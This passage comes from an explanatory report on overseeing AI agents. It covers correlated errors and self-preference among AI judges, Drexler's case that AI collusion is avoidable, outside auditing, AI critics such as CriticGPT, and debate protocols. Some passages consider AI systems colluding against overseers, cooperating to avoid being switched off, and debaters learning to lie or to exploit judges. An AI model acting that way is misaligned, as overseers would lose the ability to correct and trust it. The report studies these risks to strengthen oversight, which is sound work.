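independent verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number would have been worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

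How much two models' errors overlap depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured errors on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, and an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts of real events, Claude's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.74. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. An overseer therefore can't establish that two models are independent in general, and would have to measure how much their errors overlap on work like the agent's.

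That measurement needs correct answers, which overseers often lack. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests an indirect test that doesn't need them. Compression software shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. Tieman and Markou applied this idea to 38 models, after removing the effect of how often each character appeared, then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. The chance-adjusted score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in what the models' answers meant did not predict shared errors. An overseer could run the test with few resources when choosing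 an analyst, but nobody has yet shown that analysts chosen this way catch more faults.

### Favouring familiar work

An analyst could also be biased towards approving its own work or a related model's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias using only criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. They measured how often each judge model wrongly passed an answer that had failed a criterion. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to make this error for their own answers than for those of unrelated models. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make it for its own answers, but it was also the most accurate judge, so these errors may still have been a small share of its verdicts. Many judges also favoured other models from their own family.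 A panel of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Hiding the author's name seems to be a poor remedy for an AI judge's bias toward its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, even though they didn't know who had written them. When the researchers revealed the names, the bias shrank by about 8%. The judges apparently respond to something in the answers, which the manager can't remove by deleting a signature from the code.

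However, a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated this explanation from self-preference. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how strongly it preferred that answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the preference again. If the judge prefers the replacement just as strongly, poor judgement explains its preference without any bias towards its own answers.

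This accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in their reproductions of four earlier studies, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The bias almost disappeared on mathematics but remained large for some models on other tasks. On general-knowledge questions it had got wrong, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own answer 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues tested older models than GPT-5, so their correction can't be applied directly to the figure of 20 times. But it shows that overseers should be wary of any measure of self-preference without such a control.

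Under either explanation, the manager has an analyst that approves faulty work, but the remedies differ. A more competent analyst would fix bad judgement, even if that analyst came from the same family as the agent, whereas fixing favouritism would require a different family or different training.

None of these experiments shows an AI analyst deliberately protecting an agent, as the bribed supervisor does in Tirole's model. A preference for familiar work is more like a shared error than a shared interest. Whether more capable systems would cooperate against their overseers is a separate question, which people have so far argued mostly without experiments.

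### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

In 2022 Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that people could use even superintelligent AI systems to check one another without trusting any of them. He was responding to the common assumption that such systems would inevitably collude. His argument has three premises.

1. Circumstances determine how hard it is to collude. A few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly will find it easy. It is hard for many different systems with opposed tasks, limited communication and little shared knowledge, particularly if a single defector can expose the plan.
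2. Developers can create the unfavourable circumstances. They can train systems on different information, restrict which ones exchange messages, and use models that carry no memory from one problem to the next.
3. Developers have other reasons to do this. Competing proposals improve the quality of answers, and varied critics catch weak ones.

Drexler concludes that collusion is avoidable and that adding untrusted systems can make the whole safer. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a restatement from January 2025, describes how this might work in practice. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find problems with them. People use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents carry it out, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

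Critics of the first premise doubt that circumstances will constrain systems far more intelligent than their designers. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, they may find a way to do it that nobody foresaw, perhaps by predicting one another's choices without communicating. Giving them different goals would not prevent this. Two systems that want very different futures might still rather toss a coin for control of the world than have people switch them both off. Only exactly opposed goals would leave them nothing to gain from cooperating, and developers don't know how to set goals that precisely.

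Drexler replies that critics who call collusion inevitable are making a claim about every possible arrangement of AI systems, so they need an argument that covers them all. One example of an arrangement that fails is not enough, because Drexler claims only that some arrangements work. The reply is fair, but it is less helpful to an overseer, who needs to know whether a particular arrangement works.

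The second premise is harder to satisfy with the systems that companies build. Large language models learn from much of the same text, so they share a lot of knowledge. It is also difficult to restrict communication between models that operate on the internet, and copies of one model may have no reason to betray one another. Drexler accepts that overseers may sometimes have to treat copies as a single source, but argues that they can still limit what each copy learns about the others.

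As for the third premise, developers have so far found large general models more convenient than collections of narrow ones. They can give one model many roles by changing its instructions, as Sumner did when copies of Claude wrote and reviewed the code for Bun. This costs less than building a separate system for each role, but it loses much of the diversity that Drexler's argument relies on.

The risk of collusion also depends on the number of systems. Drexler's reasoning could hold for a large, carefully designed group even if two unconstrained systems would collude once they were intelligent enough. A manager with one agent and one analyst is in that weaker position, although an analyst that can prove a fault to the manager does not need other systems to support its claim.

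Even if every premise is true, the argument covers only deliberate cooperation. Two systems with opposite goals and no way to communicate can both overlook the same memory fault. The shared errors that have been measured are therefore a more immediate problem for overseers than collusion, and giving the systems opposing roles may do little to prevent them.

### Developers that assess their own models

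OpenAI's internal monitoring uses AI reviewers and investigators to oversee the company's own agents. A developer has good reasons to use its own model for this work. The model may be the most capable one available, and it can read confidential logs and activations without those leaving the company. It can produce excellent evidence, but it is likely to make some of the same errors as the agent and may be biased toward the agent's style of work, and the company that runs it wants to release the product.

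*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that no improvement in method can make a self-assessment fully credible, for the same reason that companies don't audit their own financial statements. The paper promotes its own alternative, in which independent professionals set the criteria and automated systems apply them. It also points out that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one.

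Outsiders could supply the model, the money or the access, and each would change something different.

| Change | What it improves | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses another company's model as the analyst | The analyst no longer favours its own family's work, and may share fewer errors with the agent than a copy would | The developer still picks the analyst, selects the evidence and decides what to publish |
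| An outside body chooses and pays whoever runs the analyst | The developer can't punish a bad report by withholding payment | The analyst sees the same evidence and may share the same errors |
| Outsiders decide which logs and systems to inspect | The evidence no longer depends on the developer's selection | The analyst may still share the agent's errors, and the developer may be able to withdraw access |

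Using an outside model as the analyst helps if the alternative is a copy of the agent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Errors were not clearly more correlated within a model family than across families. The manager would therefore gain something by replacing a copy of the agent with any other model, but not necessarily more by choosing one from another company.

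If an outside body, such as a regulator, pays for an AI analyst, the people who run it will have less reason to soften its report or to keep trying different analysts until one approves. The funding won't make the analyst better at reading code. Similarly, auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them, although the auditors were no better at measuring smoke.

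The most obvious gap at present is outside evaluators' limited access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most can use a model only as any customer can. Outside evaluation is voluntary for developers, and only a few take part regularly. The *system cards* that developers publish with new models sometimes leave out the evaluators' names or methods, and companies often update a model without giving outsiders a chance to assess it again. Evaluators with only customer access can question the model and test its behaviour, but they can't read the logs of what it did inside the company and have to rely on the developer's word for that.

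Needing access to a developer's models can also give an outside evaluator a conflict of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Legal protection for researchers and a guaranteed right of access would reduce that pressure without requiring a better analyst.

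### The cost of a weaker outside analyst

An outside analyst may also be less capable than the developer's own. The judges that Hossain and colleagues tested roughly illustrate this trade-off between independence and capability. Errors by small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by leading models, but the small models were right only 66% of the time.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements and gets 80 wrong, which is about the error rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The next table applies the average correlations to two possible analysts and adds a coin toss for comparison.

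| Analyst | Wrong judgements it disputes, out of 80 | Correct judgements it disputes, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, 92% accurate, errors correlated at 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| A small open-weight model, 66% accurate, errors correlated at 0.07 | 44 | 304 |
| A coin toss | 40 | 460 |

The small model disputes 12 more of the agent's errors than the leading model does, but the overseer has to look into 348 disputes instead of 64. If each dispute takes a minute to settle, the extra checking may be worthwhile. If the overseer can't settle them and follows the small model, the error rate rises from 8% to 34%. The coin's errors are independent of the agent's, but the coin is useless, so independence helps only if the analyst is also more accurate than chance.

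Combining strong and weak analysts had mixed results. On the main set of responses, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six leading and five small models. On a safety set, where the three leading models averaged only 71%, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three-model vote 68.0%. A less capable outside analyst may therefore add most on questions where the developer's model lacks its usual advantage. These may well include the hardest safety judgements, but an overseer would need some trusted answers to check whether they do.

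Independence matters most when nobody can test the analyst's report. A programmer can confirm a reported memory fault regardless of who built the analyst. But if the analyst is the developer's own model and it reports no problems, the manager has to consider whether it would have detected a mistake made by a system so similar to itself.

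## AI critics that point out faults

An AI critic points out a fault in the work, and the overseer can then check the claim by looking at the line of code, the source or the counterexample.

Accurate criticisms differ in how much the overseer must take on trust. For example, an agent might write a program that averages a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty. If a critic reports only that the program is wrong, the overseer has no specific claim to check. If it reports that line 40 fails on an empty list because it divides by the length of the list, a programmer can check that in a minute, but someone who can't read code still has to trust it. If the critic supplies a short test that runs the program on an empty list, anyone can watch it crash.

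*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls evidence of a fault a *witness* if a person can check it against a small part of the work. A valid witness proves that the work is wrong, but if no critic finds one, the work may still contain errors that these critics missed.

Researchers tested AI critics on mathematics. Eight models wrote 352 questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. When a panel of AI judges was not unanimous on a dispute, people with advanced degrees settled it. When a single model settled the disputes instead, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed, even if that model was GPT-3.5, the weakest of them. But some wrong answers survived. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 160 contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong.

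Test cases that reproduce a fault have also changed how programmers treat bug reports from AI systems. Open-source projects had learned to distrust AI-written reports because so many were false. *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, a post by Mozilla, describes a batch of reports from Anthropic that came with minimal test cases, so Mozilla's staff could quickly reproduce each fault. According to Anthropic, Mozilla then encouraged the company to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, and Anthropic eventually submitted 112 reports. Mozilla's engineers could see that an input crashed the browser without trusting Claude or Anthropic, but they still had to decide whether the crash was a security problem.

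### Critics of summaries and code

OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested early AI critics on summaries of stories and articles. Participants tried to find as many faults in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms from an AI model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had planted. Participants found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

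The AI's help did not seem to make people much more gullible. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they did not. Because people with help wrote more criticisms, the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. The test was fairly easy, however, because anyone could check a criticism against the original text.

Saunders and colleagues also looked for faults that a model detects but does not state. They had a model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed or people's ratings of how severe the faults it named were. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better summaries, so the estimate contained information that the criticisms left out. Larger models did not close this gap. Among simpler tasks, a logic problem showed a similar gap, but addition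 and reading comprehension showed the reverse.

The model need not be concealing anything. It may recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes without being able to identify a particular mistake. An overseer who relies only on criticisms they can check may therefore lose some accuracy by ignoring the critic's overall verdict.

Two years later OpenAI trained a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they already knew about the inserted bugs. A second model learned to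 predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also found mistakes nobody had planted when researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it found something to criticise.

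The 63% preference figure is less clear. The abstract reports that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. The results on inserted bugs are better evidence, since people may prefer a critique for its style.

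### The cost of invented faults

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and OpenAI acknowledged that these sometimes led its reviewers to make mistakes. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a real bug and more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

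predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus made critiques more complete but also produced more invented faults. People working with CriticGPT improved on this trade-off. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, because they deleted some of its claims. They still reported more false bugs than people working without it.

How many false alarms an overseer should accept depends on how hard they are to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. They want it to report findings with a high value of

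P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves 120 minutes of work, checking a report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further 20. A report is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the overseer can't read code and needs 100 minutes to get an answer from someone who can, the chance has to be above about 86%. The people who most need a critic can therefore tolerate the fewest false alarms, and a critic that reports less to avoid them will also miss more bugs.

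Better access to evidence can make AI critics more accurate. Trębacz and colleagues found that an AI code reviewer that could read the whole project and run the code caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, but the rate was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. When the researchers cut the reviewer's thinking time, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on the agent's code than on human code. Differences in the code could explain either result, but so could blind spots shared by the agent and the reviewer.

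### When a weaker judge benefits from a critic

People could check most of the criticisms in these experiments fairly easily. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a harder case, where the judge is less capable than both the critic and the system that does the work. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid of colours.

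A model wrote an answer as the proposer. The same model, acting as critic, then decided whether it agreed, whereas the debaters in some earlier experiments could not choose their side. The proposer and critic argued their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model read the exchange and judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

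The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For correct answers,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct answers the judge approves, FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. The same calculation for wrong answers counts how well the judge rejects them, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Take the earlier agent that delivers 100 pieces of software, of which 20 are faulty. An overseer who approves them all is right 80% of the time, but scores 0.89 on the working pieces and 0 on the faulty ones, for a macro-F1 of only 0.44. An overseer who is right about 90% of each group scores 0.86.

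The table compares consultancy with debate for the five pairs of models. The column on checking gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some verification of its own.

| Proposer and critic → judge | Tasks | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all verdicts | Verdicts the judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
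| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, where judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more correct ones. In the other two, the changes in macro-F1 were too small to distinguish from chance. Giving the judge simpler instructions reduced the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so the benefit across the three pairs was between about 7 and 16 points.

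Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees the answer alone. The critic had this advantage in the three successful pairs but no meaningful advantage in the other two. All the proposer models, including those in the unsuccessful pairs, were better at checking answers than at producing them, so the general claim that checking is easier than doing is not enough to predict whether a critic will help a particular judge.

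The judge must also verify the criticism rather than just summarise it. In one successful case, a program was supposed to build a tree whose branches added up to a requested total. The critic objected that the program accepted totals that were too small to be possible. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, then tried a new example with three nodes. The program accepted a total of 3, although the smallest possible was 5.

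The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem, approving a faulty program after the critic correctly pointed out that it failed when the input was zero. In its table of checks, the judge credited the program with a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and it approved the program with 99% confidence. Tracing the short program with an input of zero would have confirmed the failure.

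Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. On 94–99% of tasks in the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and one critique reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange, at about a quarter to half the cost. In a preliminary test on two of the programming pairs, adding more argument from the proposer's side, through a second consultant with its own answer, did not clearly improve results in one pair and made them worse in the other.

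These conditions are a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the study cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models. The checking figures come from Claude Opus, which classified the judges' written reasoning, and its classifications were not systematically compared with human ratings. Every task had an answer that a computer could check, so the researchers leave open whether the results apply to work such as designing experiments.

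Another test supports the condition about the critic's advantage. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that also served as critic, the gain from the critic fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one when neither had a critic, so it had less to gain from one.

### Checking a claim and accepting testimony

In the successful pairs, the judges who saw a critique scored within three points of the critic. They could have done this by checking its claims well or by copying its verdict. The records of checking suggest that the judges did more than copy, but the hint experiments showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. A more direct test would give the judge invented faults and count how many it accepts.

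Such a test would show whether overseers depend less on the AI system's self-reports or have only shifted their dependence elsewhere. Suppose an overseer approves a program unless there is a reason to reject it, and never makes a mistake when checking a fault that has been pointed out.

| Program | Critic's report | Overseer who checks | Overseer who takes the critic's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Names the fault | Rejects | Rejects |
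| Faulty | No faults found | Approves | Approves |
| Sound | Invents a fault | Approves | Rejects |
| Sound | No faults found | Approves | Approves |

Checking the faults a critic reports changes the result only when the critic invents one. The critic can then no longer cause the overseer to reject a sound program. The overseer's dependence on the critic therefore falls from 1 to 0 for sound programs, but stays at 1 for faulty ones because the verdict still changes if the critic fails to report the fault. A critic reduces the overseer's dependence on the agent's claim that the work is sound, but the overseer now depends on the critic to find faults.

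Using more critics makes it less likely that a fault goes unreported. Unlike a panel of AI judges, critics don't need a majority, since a single critic that finds a real fault can prove it to the overseer. A fault that every critic misses will still get through, and each additional critic adds false alarms for the overseer to check.

The value of a criticism depends on what its reader can do with it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that training with criticism from a weaker model can improve a stronger one, even if the criticism suggests only a general direction for revision. A capable model may be able to use a vague hint to improve its answer, but an overseer who knows less than the critic needs a more specific claim and some way to test it.

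### Faults the overseer cannot check

The manager who can't read Rust gains little from learning which line releases a block of memory too early. But the manager could ask the critic for an input that crashes the new version of Bun, then run it on both the new and old versions. If only the new version crashes, the manager has good evidence of a fault without understanding its cause. The manager could also pay a programmer to examine that one line, which would cost far less than reviewing a million lines and would not rely on another AI system.

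Even a failed test can mislead someone who doesn't know what the program should do. Elasky and colleagues examined BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming exercises, and an automated review found problems with the instructions or tests in 646 of them. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which is impossible, so every correct program failed. A critic could truthfully report that a program fails this test, and an overseer who ran the test would wrongly conclude that the program was faulty.

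Other faults can't be traced to a single place in the code. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, and most of their examples were short. The manager's million lines of code could contain two components that each work alone but make incompatible assumptions about when the other will finish. If the failure is rare, the critic may be unable to produce a test that triggers it reliably, and the manager would have only an explanation that no one but an expert could assess.

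Marro and colleagues offer a partial solution for work too obscure to check. In their system, a critic can object that an answer leaves out a necessary step, and the answer fails if the judges uphold the objection. An overseer could likewise refuse to approve work until the agent supplies whatever is missing. This helps because it is often easier to notice a missing explanation than to tell whether the work is wrong.

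Criticism of a research plan can be hard to settle. If a critic objects that a set of questions measures whether a model recognises a test rather than whether it is honest, the overseer can disguise the questions and see whether the answers change. But if the critic objects that results from today's models will not hold for the next generation, nobody can test this yet. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading criticism of good work may look the same as a sound criticism of bad work. An overseer who rejects the plan on the critic's word now depends on the critic instead of the agent that proposed it, however specific the objection sounds. They can ask the agent to reply, but then they have to judge an argument between two systems that may both understand the subject better than they do.

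## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

When a critic attacks a piece of work and the agent defends it, the overseer has to decide between them. Debate turns this exchange into a contest between two AI systems of similar ability that only one can win. The overseer judges the contest and does not have to trust either system, as long as each debater can expose the other's false claims and gains by doing so.

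### The rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most useful true information.
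5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each debater better at winning.

Unlike the paid advocates in economic models, the debaters choose which answers to defend, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater that answers falsely will usually lose to one that points out the falsehood, and both will learn to answer truthfully from the start.

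After training, developers can skip the debate and use the system's first answer. This uses fewer resources, but the person who receives the answer is then reading an ordinary self-report and trusting that training made the system honest. An overseer who wants to depend less on self-reports would benefit more from a debate about the specific piece of work.

### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. One debater wrote the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step and arrives at the right value. The reviewer then disputes a single step, in which the function calls a library (a package of ready-made code). The coder cites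 the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version.

The judge now only has to find out which version the servers run, which the manager of the Rust rewrite could do without reading any Rust.

The version number settles the dispute only because the coder didn't challenge anything else. The manager hasn't confirmed that the version affects the function's result, but the coder had good reason to say so if it didn't. Debates can be short because the judge treats any claim a debater doesn't challenge as agreed. Irving and colleagues apply the same rule to changes of position. In their holiday example, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob replies with Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bob has already shown that her first answer was wrong.

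The same method works for some questions that are far too large for the judge to examine. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims four in 0–7 and three in 8–15. Bob disputes the upper half, so Alice splits it again, claiming two primes in 8–11 and one in 12–15. Bob disputes 8–11, and she claims one prime in 8–9 and one in 10–11. Bob disputes 8–9, and Alice must claim that 9 is prime. The judge can see that 9 is 3 × 3, and before this step has only had to check that each pair of counts adds up to the previous claim. A range of about a million numbers would need only 20 halvings.

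Irving and colleagues generalise this using *complexity classes*, which group problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a procedure H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*.

| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(*q*) | P |
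| One adviser's argument *x* | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| An argument *x* and an opponent's reply *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that can grow with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". In the third row, the first debater wins if it can find an argument that the judge accepts no matter how the other debater replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, including perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. With perfect debaters and a long enough debate, a judge limited to P can decide every problem in PSPACE.

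This is an analogy, as the paper acknowledges. The analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. In the paper's only experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. Two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, and 74.4% of the time without that rule. Neither debater could misreport a pixel. An overseer has that advantage only if the evidence comes from somewhere the agent can't alter.

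### What debate takes for granted

The case for debate needs several assumptions, each of which someone has disputed.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| An honest debater can find the flaw in a false case | Neither debater may be able to locate it |
| The judge can tell a sound point from a persuasive one | People favour what they already believe, and presentation sways them |
| One line of argument can stand for the whole dispute | Some verdicts depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together |
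| Training leads debaters to argue honestly | A debater may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead |
| The debaters notice different things | Copies of one model may overlook the same fault |

Irving and colleagues raised several of these problems themselves. They suggest handling the weighing of evidence by having one debater summarise everything relevant and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces combine simply, as counts of primes do, but they aren't sure that it works in general, and a research plan would be a hard case.

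They also worry that honesty could be unstable in training. If both debaters become honest, they may lose the ability to catch lies for lack of practice, and one of them can then start lying and win for a while.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often keep an honest one from locating the error. In what they call an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but only a few of the argument's many steps are flawed, and neither debater can tell which.

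Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false but can't tell which, because knowing would help to factor the number, and the security of a common form of encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers. Whichever claim the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater splits it again.

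A judge could probably detect this trick, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano found the physics debates more worrying, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied and saw no reliable way for a judge to tell these arguments from honest ones. An honest expert may also need a long argument to explain something to a layperson, and the opponent can always object that it probably contains a mistake.

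Checking steps at random helps only with some arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single wrong one ruins the conclusion, a judge who checks 50 has a 5% chance of finding it. If at least 100 steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, a judge who checks 50 would find an error in a false case more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

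One solution is to have the debaters write down the whole argument before they begin. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, under suitable rules, the debater with the correct answer then has the higher expected reward, even if its computing power is limited. But writing everything down first removes much of debate's appeal. For the Rust rewrite, the agent would have to document every part of a million lines of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

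### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, no longer requires the honest side to locate the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. At the end, a human judges a claim simple enough to settle. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was, and she loses the same amount if she gets the direction wrong.

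Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a human could judge that part immediately, she would be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 each time, and wrong once and lose 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob can therefore reject the overall claim without finding the false part, and Alice gains nothing by hiding it. To persuade Bob that a piece of software works, Alice would need to supply enough reliable tests, even though he is unsure about each one. If the code contains a fault that neither can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she will struggle to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

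The proof has two parts. An honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only if two further conditions hold. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and its argument must be *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole:

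P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

where ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, and the same 1% doubt could sink it completely.

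The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is sensible for an overseer who fears approving bad work more than rejecting good work, but it could exclude a lot of correct arguments. Many arguments about software fail if a single step does, unless someone can restate them with overlapping evidence.

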